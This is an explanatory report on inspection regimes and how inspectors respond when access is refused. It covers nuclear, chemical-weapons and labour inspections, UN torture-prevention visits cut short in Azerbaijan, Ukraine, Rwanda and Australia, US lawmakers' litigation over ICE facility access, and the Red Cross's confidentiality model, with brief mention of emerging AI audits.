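# What inspectors can do when they are refused access

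## What access inspectors are owed and how it gets blocked

An inspection regime is a set of rules that allows outsiders to enter a site, examine equipment, read records or interview people to check whether the site's operator is complying with a law or agreement. Such regimes cover prisons, factories, nuclear plants and chemical sites, and governments and companies are now building them for artificial intelligence (AI). In a model audit, outsiders examine an AI model and its developer's safety practices, using access that the public does not have. In a compute audit, outsiders check AI chips and data centres to establish where the chips are and what their owners use them for.

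None of these regimes works unless people at the site let inspectors in, and sometimes they refuse. The inspectors' options then depend a good deal on where their right to enter came from.

### Treaties, statutes and promises

An access right is an inspector's legal or contractual entitlement to enter a place, examine a system, see records or interview people. Treaties create such rights for international inspectors, and some grant far more access than others. States that join the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) must admit a UN subcommittee to any place where they hold people against their will. The subcommittee chooses which places to visit and which prisoners to interview, and it interviews them without witnesses.

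Nuclear inspectors get less access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for its agreements with states. On a routine visit, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and read agreed records. If that leaves a question open, the agency can ask for a special inspection, either outside the routine schedule or at an undeclared location. But the template grants this extra access "in agreement with the State".

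Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can have international inspectors sent at short notice to a site in another member's territory that it suspects of a violation. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts these challenge inspections as a key element of the treaty's checks. The suspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

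A statute binds people and firms directly. For example, the labour inspection convention in "The World and Japan" Database (1947) requires countries to empower labour inspectors by law to enter workplaces "freely and without previous notice", day or night. Treaty rights often need a statute too, because the owner of a chemical plant is not a party to the treaty. According to the energy department, DESNZ, Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law.

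The remaining source of access is a contract or a voluntary promise. A customer can write a right to audit into a supply contract, and can sue or end the contract if the supplier refuses to let the auditor in, but a voluntary promise offers no such remedy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), technology companies agreed at the White House in September 2026 to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year. The pledges were still voluntary, and there was no deadline for the auditors to finish.

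Outsiders also cannot tell when a company has broken its promises if they have never seen the terms. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates urged President Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced AI systems.

### Who can force the door

A factory inspector who is refused entry can usually return with a judge's order. In the United States, the workplace safety agency, OSHA, needs either the employer's consent or a warrant to inspect, according to the summary of a 1978 Supreme Court ruling in NOAA's *Workplace Inspections*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Objection to inspection*, officials should preferably obtain the warrant *ex parte*, meaning that they ask the judge without telling the employer. An employer who still refuses entry is then defying a court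 order.

Inspectors sent to check on a state have no such court to go to. The police at the gate work for the government that is refusing access. That government also issued the inspectors' visas, and no international judge commands officers who could force entry. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto that.

The wording of inspectors' rights can matter little, as Iraq showed after 1991. UN weapons inspectors had almost unlimited powers there, including the power to destroy illegal items on the spot, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*. But Duelfer, in *Prospects remain dim for inspectors allowed in sites*, thought that Iraq's lack of cooperation and the Security Council's "inability to force compliance" limited what they could achieve.

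### Forms of refusal

A refusal is any act by the inspected party that stops an inspection the inspector is entitled to make. The simplest is an open "no" at the gate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects medicine factories around the world, lists subtler ones in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024), and several of the examples below follow that list.

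| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Refused entry | Staff at a drug plant leave the door locked when the investigator arrives. |
| Delay | Managers leave the investigator in a conference room with no documents and nobody to question. |
| Denied visas or rejected inspectors | A government objects to one proposed inspector after another, or sits on their visa applications. |
| Sites or rooms put off limits | A prison governor shows the visitors every wing but one. |
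| Withheld records | A firm hands over a spreadsheet after deleting some of its columns. |
| Supervised interviews | A guard stays within earshot while a prisoner talks to the visitors. |
| Removed cameras | A nuclear operator takes down the cameras that inspectors installed. |

The FDA considers a factory to have refused inspection if it merely ignores an investigator's calls while people are plainly at work inside. The same applies if the factory sends its staff home and tells the investigator that it is making nothing that day.

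Nuclear inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material or equipment is, built from seals, cameras and visits. Removing a camera damages that record in a way that locking a door may not. A locked room may look much the same when it is opened a month later, but inspectors can't recover a month of footage that was never recorded, so they have to reconstruct what moved in the meantime, if they can.

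Whether an act counts as a refusal depends on the inspection regime. A state may send escorts with IAEA inspectors, provided that the escorts do not delay or impede them. But if an escort is in the room while a torture-prevention team interviews a prisoner, the state has broken its promise of private interviews.

The rules on rejecting inspectors are even less clear. Under the IAEA template, a state may object to any individual inspector, before or after appointment, and the agency must then propose someone else. Only "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections goes to the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it. A pattern of objections can therefore be unlawful even if each objection is lawful, and somebody has to decide when the pattern began. Visas raise the same difficulty because the template's standard is "as quickly as possible", with no set number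 of days.

### Lawful objections and real inability

Most regimes let the host delay or limit access in some cases, but a lawful objection must rest on a ground that the rules provide. Under the United Nations protocol, a state may object to a visit to a particular prison or other place of detention only if it has a pressing reason to do with defence, public safety, a natural disaster or serious unrest inside, and only while the problem temporarily prevents the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. The New Zealand Government's *Crimes of Torture Amendment Act 2006* (2006) requires a minister to make the objection in writing and for a temporary period. This is useful because it puts a named official and a ground on record and means the objection has to end.

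Sometimes the host is willing to let inspectors in but can't, perhaps because of fighting on the road or a riot in the cell block. More often the obstacle is routine. The FDA accepts that a plant may be closed for scheduled maintenance, that records may be in a warehouse elsewhere or not yet translated into English, and that an investigator must put on a sterile gown before entering a sterile room.

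On the first day, inspectors can find it hard to tell whether a host is unable to grant access or is refusing it. The host's next offer tends to show the difference. A plant that is really closed can give a reopening date, and the FDA expects a firm with a good reason for withholding records to agree with it on how long the delay will last. A state that cites danger can propose another site or route. If the dates keep slipping and the explanations keep changing, the claim of inability loses credibility, though no rule can define exactly when.

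### Why an innocent party might refuse

It would be convenient if only the guilty refused. They don't, and the history of arms control is full of other motives.

Fear of espionage is the oldest reason for refusing inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection for decades. The Arms Control Association recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared the would-be inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, and said he knew what cats were like. His suspicion had some basis, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections partly to embarrass Moscow. Khrushchev still came to regret the stubbornness.

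Governments also worry that inspectors looking for a banned weapon will learn military secrets about permitted ones. Some argue that because they have few secrets, they must guard them more closely. Companies worry about trade secrets, and biotechnology firms resisted intrusive checks under the Biological Weapons Convention largely because they feared leaks to competitors.

The inspectors themselves can also be distrusted. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war, promised to throw out any staff member he found working for "other agencies".

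Sovereignty is the hardest motive to assess because it is easy to invoke. When Iraq offered to readmit inspectors, it stipulated that they respect its "dignity, sovereignty, and territorial integrity", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. The think tank, which favoured a hard line, read the conditions as a way to make the inspections ineffective, though a government with nothing to hide could have set the same conditions.

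All this limits how much anyone can infer from a refusal. People readily draw an adverse inference, meaning they treat a refusal as evidence that the refuser has something to hide. The Arms Control Association expects that a state which withheld files as irrelevant would raise suspicion "to a high level". It also suggests that some of Iraq's most outrageous behaviour in the 1990s may have occurred because inspectors stumbled on sensitive papers unrelated to weapons. The strength of the inference depends on how many innocent parties would also have refused.

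A host with innocent motives for refusing access can use managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The chemical weapons rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describe it in unusual detail. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

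In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. It may protect national security but may not use that right to hide a breach. It must also give some access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, which limits how long it can negotiate.

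Managed access works best when the inspectors' question is narrow, such as whether a tank contains nerve agent, because the answer reveals little else about the plant. Answering broader questions reveals more and leaves more room for dispute. Still, if a host turns down a fair offer of managed access, few innocent explanations for the refusal remain.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of responses to refusal. No single regime has every rung, and the order varies, but from mildest to harshest the ladder runs roughly like this:

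1. Recorded protest: the inspectors write down what happened and object to it. An American appeals ruling on vLex describes the drill for workplace inspectors, who stop, try to find out the reason for the refusal and report it to their superiors.
2. Suspension: the inspectors halt the visit, and perhaps leave the country, until the host gives assurances that it will stop obstructing them.
3. Publicity: the inspectors or their parent body tell the world about the refusal. This stings most where the findings would otherwise stay confidential.
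4. Referral: the inspectors or their governing body pass the refusal to a body with power to punish, such as the UN Security Council or a court.
5. Loss of rights: the refuser forfeits benefits of membership, such as a vote or technical assistance.
6. Loss of market access: the refuser may no longer sell its product. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* puts the American rule for medicines bluntly: let the FDA in, or you can't market the product.
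7. Compulsion: somebody with the power to do so opens the place by force, which means a warrant at home and, at the extreme, an army abroad.

Force is the most severe response to refused access and the least certain between states. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2004) publication was convinced that the Security Council would have authorised it if Iraq had gone back to evading inspectors. Duelfer, as already noted, doubted that the council could compel anything. The invasion happened before either view could be tested.

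Some inspectors have few ways to escalate when they are refused access. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Obligations of States parties to the Optional Protocol* (2014) provides for suspending a visit, seeking assurances, ending the visit, making a public statement, releasing preliminary findings, and using "good offices", meaning quiet diplomacy through the UN. It does not provide for fines or loss of rights.

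Other regimes skip the milder responses and use an automatic consequence, a penalty that a rule imposes once a refusal has lasted a fixed time, with little or no new political decision. American medicines law comes close to this. When a factory obstructs an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated, whatever they contain. But the law sets no fixed time limit, and officials still judge whether the factory's excuse was reasonable.

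While the dispute over access escalates, inspectors rely on substitute evidence gathered without entry, such as satellite images, samples, leaked records or testimony from people who have left. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* relays judgements based on such evidence about North Korea, where regular vehicle movements pointed to continuing activity at one suspected site. Vehicle movements can show that a site is busy, but they are a poor guide to what it makes.

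Refusals can be compared by asking five questions. The first is who decides that a refusal has happened, which may be the inspector at the gate or a committee of governments. Under the torture protocol, the subcommittee can ask for a public statement, but a separate body, the Committee against Torture, hears the state and then decides by majority whether to make one.

The IAEA Board can demand "essential and urgent" action without waiting for a dispute to be settled, but the template sets no deadline for the Board's own decision.

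The Board can act against a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. It does not need proof of diversion, which matters a great deal when the state refusing access controls the evidence.

When inspectors are refused access, it matters who can veto the response and whether access is later restored. Inspectors who return to the same building a year later may get full access, or they may find an empty room and a gap in the record.

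## UN torture-prevention visits that were cut short: Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Rwanda and Australia

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which inspects prisons under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), has one of the broadest access rights in international law but very little power to enforce it. By early 2023 it had made more than 80 visits to over 60 countries, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*. It suspended its work in Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Rwanda and Australia because officials there had seriously obstructed it.

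| Country | Work suspended | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 14 September 2014 | Inspectors returned on 16 April 2015 | 7 months |
| Ukraine | 25 May 2016 | Inspectors returned on 5 September 2016 | 3½ months |
| Rwanda | 19 October 2017 | Subcommittee announced termination in July 2018 | 8½ months |
| Australia | 23 October 2022 | Subcommittee announced termination on 20 February 2023 | 4 months |

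### What the protocol promises

The subcommittee's 25 members are independent experts and do not represent their governments. The United Nations protocol lets them visit any place where people "are or may be" held on the orders of a public authority, or with its consent or acquiescence. This includes prisons, police cells, locked psychiatric wards and private institutions that residents can't leave at will. Because of the words "may be", an official can't keep the inspectors out just by saying that a building holds no prisoners.

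Article 14 allows only the few urgent and temporary objections already described. Governments tend to object instead that the inspectors gave no notice, that the country has its own inspectors, or that a domestic law forbids the visit. Article 14 recognises none of these objections. States can't opt out of Article 14 by attaching a reservation when they join the protocol, and Article 29 applies the whole protocol to every part of a federal state.

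In return, the subcommittee sends the government its report in confidence and publishes it only if the government asks. By the end of 2025 it had delivered 95 reports and governments had released 58, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). A government that lets the inspectors in can therefore keep their worst findings private, but blocking them may put it in the news within days.

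Each state must also set up a national preventive mechanism, a domestic monitoring body with similar rights of entry. It may consist of several organisations, which matters in the Australian case.

### From talks on the spot to a public statement

The subcommittee set out its responses to obstruction in November 2014, two months after its visit to Azerbaijan was cut short. A delegation first tries to settle the problem with officials on site, and then with their ministries. If the obstruction threatens the whole mission, the delegation can suspend the visit.

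Before resuming a suspended visit, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture requires assurances backed by "practical measures and methodologies", because another promise alone isn't enough from a government that has already broken one. If the government won't cooperate, can't give good enough assurances or obstructs the inspectors again, the subcommittee may terminate the visit, and no rule sets how long it must wait before doing so.

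As a last resort, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture can use Article 16(4) of the protocol to ask the Committee against Torture, which monitors the main convention, to make a public statement or publish the Subcommittee's confidential report. It can do this if a state refuses to cooperate or fails to act on earlier recommendations.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture first took a country to the committee under this article in 2017, without naming it publicly. The state made its case, dealt with the immediate concerns and agreed to publish its visit report, so the subcommittee considered further action unnecessary. The threat of further action seems to have worked, though outsiders can't tell how serious the case was without knowing the country.

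The two bodies first carried out the threat in November 2022, against Nicaragua. The government had refused a visit planned for 2023 and would not say what it had done about the recommendations from the previous visit, in 2014. Scoop's *Nicaragua* (2022) records that the government also ignored repeated requests for private meetings. Confidencial quoted the subcommittee's chair, Suzanne Jabbour, as saying that the subcommittee had never met "such a total refusal to cooperate".

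The committee made a statement and published the 2014 report. Jabbour hoped that publication would have a preventive effect and help people working in the country. By then the findings were eight years old, and the response included no way to get inspectors into prisons. In 2025, Nicaragua announced that it was leaving the UN Human Rights Council.

### Azerbaijan lets the inspectors back in

The subcommittee had planned to visit Azerbaijan from 8 to 17 September 2014, and the authorities had promised it unrestricted access. They kept the delegation out of several places of detention, which the subcommittee did not name, and stopped it from finishing its work at others. After the delegation halted its work, some members stayed for talks. Its head, Aisha Shujune Muhammad, met the deputy foreign minister two days later, according to UN News' *Citing ‘official obstruction,’ UN body dealing with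 torture suspends Azerbaijan visit* (2014).

Before the inspectors returned, the government assured them of unhindered access to all places of detention "in the whole country", as Muhammad put it in Turan's *UN torture prevention body due back in Azerbaijan 16-24 April* (2015). This time the government kept its word, and the delegation visited police stations, prisons, psychiatric hospitals and the investigative isolation units of the Ministry of National Security, the country's intelligence service. It also held confidential interviews, according to UN News' *During Azerbaijan visit, UN experts welcome 'unhindered access' to places of detention*.

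Muhammad confirmed that the inspectors had been given access but said that Azerbaijan still did not guarantee detainees basic safeguards, such as seeing a lawyer or a doctor. The suspension had secured access, which is all a suspension can be expected to do. But the inspectors had arrived seven months late and could not see what the blocked sites had looked like in September.

### Ukraine and the prisoners who were moved

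The delay mattered more in Ukraine. The delegation began work on 19 May 2016 and got into every prison on its schedule. It then tried to make unscheduled visits to offices of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) in Mariupol and Kramatorsk, in the eastern conflict zone, but the SBU turned it away. According to *Secret places of detention* (Pechonchyk, 2016), the head of the SBU, Vasyl Hrytsak, justified the refusal by saying that nobody was being held in the offices and that they contained classified equipment, weapons and documents. He also asked whether the CIA or the FBI would open its basements to visitors.

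A deputy justice minister gave another reason, claiming that the delegation included a Russian, but its four members came from Britain, Estonia, the Philippines and Moldova.

Classified equipment is a real concern, but it calls for managed access. The SBU could have covered the equipment or locked the documents away before letting the inspectors look for cells. In *Outrage as the Security Service shames Ukraine by blocking torture monitors*, Coynash (2016) asked why the SBU could not open the doors of the empty offices if nobody was detained there.

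There was good reason to draw an adverse inference in this case. UN human rights monitors had already reported that, as of February 2016, 20 to 30 people were being held illegally in the SBU's building in Kharkiv, another eastern city. On 25 July and 2 August, between the delegation's two visits, the SBU released 13 people from that compound. Amnesty International's *Ukraine* (2016) recounts how one of them, Vyktor Ashykhin, spent 597 days in secret detention. Guards moved the prisoners around to hide them from monitors, and on an earlier occasion had cleaned and aired the cells to remove traces of them. One of the moves was on 20 May 2016, the day after the UN delegation started work. The timing suggests that the guards were hiding prisoners from the delegation, although Ashykhin could not know which visitors they had in mind.

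Talks had begun almost at once. By 27 May the government had agreed to work on the access problem, according to the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *UN torture prevention experts welcome positive talks on resuming Ukraine visit* (2016). In September the inspectors entered SBU facilities. Malcolm Evans, who led the delegation, said the access had "greatly assisted" its report, according to OHCHR's *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016). The SBU claimed to have opened all its premises in several regions.

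The releases can't be credited to the suspension alone, because Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had given Ukraine's chief military prosecutor a list of 16 people believed to be in the Kharkiv compound, and 12 of those released were on it. The SBU had more than three months to change what the inspectors would see. Much of what outsiders know about the compound comes from former prisoners who talked although the guards had told them not to.

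### Rwanda and the private interview

In October 2017, the UN delegation to Rwanda stopped work on the fifth day of a seven-day visit. It complained of obstructed access to some places of detention and threats to the confidentiality of interviews, and it feared reprisals against some of the people it had spoken to, according to African Eye Report's *Prevention of Torture* (2017).

The head of the delegation did not say whom it had been unable to interview. The EastAfrican's *UN rights team, Rwanda disagree* cites sources who said the main dispute was over Victoire Ingabire, a jailed opposition politician. If so, the government could hardly have granted the request in part. The inspectors could have agreed to look at a building from the doorway, but an interview with a guard listening is of little use and may be dangerous for the prisoner. The protocol forbids officials to punish anyone for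 talking to the inspectors, even if what the person says is false, but the inspectors can't enforce that rule after they leave the country.

Rwanda insisted it had given full access and accused the subcommittee of bad faith. Its justice minister said the country would "consider its options" on the protocol, according to The EastAfrican's *Rwanda clashes with UN agency after team terminates probe* (2017). Rwanda could leave the protocol, as any member can, with a year's notice. In December the UN Committee against Torture noted the suspension with concern, along with Rwanda's earlier decision to stop individuals and campaign groups from taking cases against it to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

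In March 2018 the subcommittee said that it would resume its visit to Rwanda. By July it had terminated the visit, the first time it had done so, because it saw "no realistic prospect" of finishing within a reasonable time, as The EastAfrican's *UN anti-torture team cancels Rwanda visit, again* reported. It did not obtain a public statement against Rwanda under Article 16(4). The first such statement was made against Nicaragua four years later.

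### Australia and the states that kept the keys

Australia ratified the protocol in 2017, but its states run most of its prisons, police cells and public psychiatric hospitals. Most of the country let the subcommittee in when it arrived in October 2022, but New South Wales and Queensland did not give it full access, and the delegation left early. It could not enter several places, make full visits to others or get all the documents it requested, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022).

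New South Wales refused on principle. Its corrections minister, Geoff Lee, defended staff who had turned the inspectors away from court cells in Queanbeyan. He argued that the state already had its own prison inspector and that jails were not places for people to wander through. Queensland made the narrower objection that state law did not let the UN inspectors enter locked psychiatric wards.

Some Australian states also thought the federal government should pay for the new domestic monitoring bodies because it had signed the treaty. This dispute may explain why they were slow to appoint monitors, but it's a weak reason for turning away a UN delegation, whose costs the UN pays.

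None of these reasons justifies refusing a visit under Article 14, and under Article 29 Australia cannot defend a refusal by saying that a state government made the decision. In October 2022 the federal government had no officials of its own at the facilities, but it could have sought legislation to make the states comply. The Australian parliament can pass laws to carry out a treaty, and those laws override conflicting state laws. The High Court confirmed this in 1983, when it upheld a federal law that stopped Tasmania from building a dam. Such a law would have taken time and provoked a fight with the states, and the federal government chose to negotiate.

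The negotiations did not produce the assurances the subcommittee wanted, and it terminated the visit in February 2023. Jabbour praised the federal authorities' cooperation but said there was "no alternative", because two states had not resolved the question of unrestricted access. A spokesperson for the federal attorney general said the government "deeply regrets" the decision and pointed to successful visits in almost all Australian jurisdictions. Both statements appeared in Dawn's *UN panel terminates visit to Australia* (2023).

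Australia was right that the inspectors had seen a good deal. But if a monitor accepts access to only most of a country, the host can choose what to leave out, and those places may be the ones that most need a visit. The subcommittee also had other uses for its time. When it announced the end of the Australian visit, it confirmed missions to eight other places, including South Africa and the Philippines, as Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023) shows.

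The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Urgent action needed following termination of UN inspection* (2023) blamed a "fragmented approach" to protecting people in detention. In the Australian NPM Network's *NPM Network Joint Statement* (2023), the country's existing monitors urged every government that had not yet done so to appoint a monitoring body, write its powers into law and fund it properly.

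Some of this has since happened. In 2023 Queensland passed a law removing the legal barriers to UN visits, including visits to psychiatric wards. The bill was already before its parliament when the subcommittee gave up, so waiting a few more months might have saved that part of the visit. The subcommittee had given Azerbaijan seven months. In April 2026 its vice-chair, Elīna Šteinerte, listed Australia among five countries that had gained national preventive mechanisms in 2025. Some Australian monitors had been working under that title since at least early 2023, so the listing probably reflects a formal step rather than a new start.

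The UN inspectors themselves had not gone back by then. They had planned eight visits for 2025 but could afford only four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, because the UN was short of cash. They saved enough money for a visit to Mexico in 2026. With so few visits, it may take years to find out whether a country that once turned the inspectors away would now let them in.

### Does suspension work only on governments that mind the embarrassment?

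A suspension works through publicity, so it ought to fail against a government that doesn't care what others think. Ukraine fits this idea well. In 2016 it depended on Western support against Russia, and within a day of the suspension its ombudsperson and the chair of parliament's human rights committee had condemned the SBU. Rwanda fits it too, since it denied everything and hinted that it might leave.

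It is harder to tell whether Azerbaijan's government minded embarrassment. It jailed several of its best-known human rights activists in 2014, which suggests it was not anxious about its image. But it was also chairing the Council of Europe's main decision-making body that autumn, and may have cared about some audiences more than others. Observers mostly judge whether a government minds embarrassment by whether it gives in, so no case could disprove the explanation that governments give in because they mind embarrassment.

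Australia is the real counterexample. The federal government was plainly embarrassed, but the inspectors still didn't get in, because the New South Wales and Queensland governments controlled access to their own places of detention. A minister in New South Wales could expect some voters to approve of his turning the UN away. In Ukraine the SBU had also acted against the wishes of other officials, but it answered to the national leadership, which could order it to let the inspectors in.

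So embarrassment seems to help when it falls on somebody who can order access, and when giving that order doesn't mean giving up too much. A government gives up less by opening an office after its prisoners have gone than by allowing a private talk with a jailed rival. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and a resumed visit may not be a full success, since a government can give up little by allowing a late inspection.

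### Public statements in Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has its own torture-prevention committee, the CPT. Its visits and reports are also confidential by default. If a state refuses to cooperate or to act on recommendations, the CPT can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members, after hearing from the state. Unlike the UN subcommittee, it doesn't have to persuade a second body first. It has used this power roughly a dozen times since 1992.

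Belgium shows that a public statement can help bring about reform. For years the CPT had asked it to guarantee a minimum level of staffing during prison officers' strikes, when prisoners could be stuck in their cells for days without showers, visits or regular meals. The committee issued a public statement in July 2017, and in 2019 Belgium passed a law requiring a minimum service. The statement was surely not the only pressure on the government. Belgium had also always let the inspectors in but ignored their advice, which is perhaps easier to solve by shaming than a refusal of access.

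The committee criticised Russia in the same way four times between 2001 and 2019, over torture and impunity in Chechnya, with little visible effect. In 2025 Russia withdrew from the convention that gave the committee its right to visit.

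## Detention monitors who go to court or keep silent

When a visit is blocked, the UN torture inspectors halt their work and say so publicly. Members of the US Congress instead sued the government after it turned them away from immigration detention centres. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss-based humanitarian organisation that visits prisoners in wartime, tries to persuade jailers in private and rarely tells the public what it has seen.

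### A right of entry in a spending law

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, holds immigrants at more than 100 detention facilities. Since 2020, Congress has included a clause, now known as Section 527, in the department's annual funding law. The clause forbids the department to use that law's funds to keep members of Congress out of any facility used to "detain or otherwise house aliens", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025). The department may ask congressional staff for 24 hours' notice, but the clause does not require members to give any.

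Section 527 also bans spending on temporary changes that alter what a visiting member of Congress sees. Congress evidently wanted members to see detention facilities as they are on an ordinary day, which is difficult if staff have had a week to clean up or move people.

ICE used to let members of Congress in unannounced, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks ICE from requiring members of Congress to provide prior notice*. In June 2025, after tense incidents involving a congresswoman and the mayor of Newark, New Jersey, ICE published new guidance. It claimed "sole and unreviewable discretion" to deny or end a visit for security reasons, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues guidance for lawmakers visiting ICE facilities*.

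The guidance still allowed members to arrive without notice, but it excluded ICE's field offices on the ground that they did not house anyone. ICE's own rules allow it to hold people in cells at those offices, normally for up to 12 hours. Later that month ICE began to require seven days' notice from members as well, and only the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, could shorten that period.

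ICE then turned members away under these rules. On 30 July, twelve House Democrats led by Joe Neguse of Colorado sued.

### An order that held for three weeks

On 17 December 2025, Judge Jia Cobb suspended both the notice rule and the exclusion of field offices while the case continued. She found that the members were likely to win, and that they would suffer irreparable harm without access because what they could learn inside was "time-sensitive and highly probative".

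The order held for 22 days. On 8 January 2026, Noem reissued the seven-day rule with one change: staff were to enforce it only with money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a spending law of July 2025. That law had given ICE $29 billion, which Section 527 does not cover. Two days later, ICE blocked three members of Congress, including Kelly Morrison of Minnesota, from entering a facility near Minneapolis. An ICE agent had shot Renee Good days earlier.

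The plaintiffs asked Cobb to treat the January rule as a breach of her December order. She declined because the rule was legally a new action, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The plaintiffs had to amend their complaint and ask for a new order, although the new rule restricted entry in the same way as the old one.

The dispute was now about accounting. A finance official at the department promised that her office would track the spending so that every charge for enforcing the rule went to the right account. Cobb was not persuaded, and on 2 February she found that creating and enforcing the rule relied on salaries, utilities and existing contracts that the restricted money paid for.

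That order protected only the thirteen plaintiffs (Morrison had joined the original twelve) and initially lasted 14 days, but Cobb extended it. The department's annual funding ran out on 14 February, and the government argued that she no longer had any lawful basis for restraining it.

On 2 March Cobb suspended the January rule anyway. This time her order covered every member of Congress, as the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Court Again Orders Trump Vance Administration to Restore Congressional Oversight* emphasised. Noem had defended the rule as a safety measure and complained of "circus-like publicity stunts". The judge replied that the government had given no concrete examples of unannounced visits causing safety problems, according to Vail Daily's *ICE appeals ruling granting Neguse and other members of Congress unannounced access*. But she would not forbid the department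 to write another notice rule, Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers* reported.

The government appealed, and on 8 May an appeals panel refused to pause Cobb's order during the appeal. One of its judges, Neomi Rao, thought the members very likely lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, but she saw no harm to the government beyond administrative inconvenience. The court scheduled argument for 3 November. The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026) listed no decision by mid-November, so Cobb's order remained in force and members could still arrive unannounced.

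### What the lawsuit won and what it cost

The members got an order that binds the officials at the gate, which the UN inspectors have never had. But the seven-day rule operated for about six months before the first ruling and for another three and a half weeks in January.

Most of the detainees whose conditions the members wanted to check in June had probably left by December. ICE booked 277,913 people into detention in the 2024 fiscal year and held about 37,700 when the year ended, which implies an average stay of roughly seven weeks.

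The order also suspended only one policy, which the government could reissue under another budget, forcing the plaintiffs to start again. A labour inspector's warrant avoids this problem because it applies to a named workplace. Part of the problem was how Congress had written the right. If a permanent law had simply said that members may enter, nobody would have needed to argue about which account paid for the guards.

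Such a law would not have settled who may sue. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole. The members in the current case say they have each lost a right of their own. In June 2026 the government asked the appeals court to dismiss the case for lack of standing, according to Law360's *DOJ Asks Appeals Court To Toss ICE Facility Access Case*.

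If the government wins on that point, Section 527 will still be law, but the members ICE turns away may have no way to enforce it. The House could try to sue as a body, but its majority would have to agree, and in 2025 and 2026 the majority belonged to the president's party.

### How the Red Cross trades silence for access

The ICRC has a treaty right to visit prisoners of war and civilians interned in a war between states. The Geneva Conventions let the detaining power delay those visits only for "imperative military necessity", and then only as an exceptional and temporary measure. In civil wars and political unrest, the ICRC can only offer its services and the government may refuse, so much of its detention work depends on consent.

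The ICRC promises confidentiality to get that consent. Its delegates discuss what they find with the prison's managers and then with more senior officials, and don't publish their reports. If a government publishes selected passages, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report, so that nobody can make a critical report look favourable. Its staff also avoid testifying about what they saw, and in 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it could not compel them to testify.

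In return the ICRC sets conditions, and it would rather not visit at all than give them up. Delegates must be able to:

- see every detainee who falls within their remit, and every part of the site those detainees use;
- talk to detainees of their choice without a guard or official present;
- record detainees' names;
- come back as often as they think necessary.

Private interviews would be worth little if an official could choose which prisoners the ICRC's delegates met. The list of prisoners' names makes it harder for someone to disappear between visits and lets the ICRC tell families where their relatives are.

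Return visits also give prisoners some protection against reprisals, which the UN inspectors feared in Rwanda. A delegate who spoke to a prisoner on one visit can ask for him by name on the next. The prisoner can then report whether the guards punished him for talking, and if he is gone, someone has to explain where he is.

### When it speaks out or leaves

The ICRC's silence has limits, which it has set out in a published policy. It may condemn a government or armed group publicly if four conditions are all met:

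1. The violations are major and are either repeated or likely to be.
2. Its delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources establish them.
3. Private representations have failed to stop them.
4. Publicity would be in the interest of the people affected.

The last of these gives the organisation wide discretion, because it has to guess how a government will treat prisoners after being publicly criticised.

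Myanmar is the best-known example. The ICRC stopped visiting prisons there after the end of 2005, when the military government insisted that members of a pro-government association accompany its delegates, which would have ended private interviews. In June 2007 the ICRC publicly condemned the government for abuses that included forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. It did not resume prison visits until January 2013, after the generals had begun political reforms.

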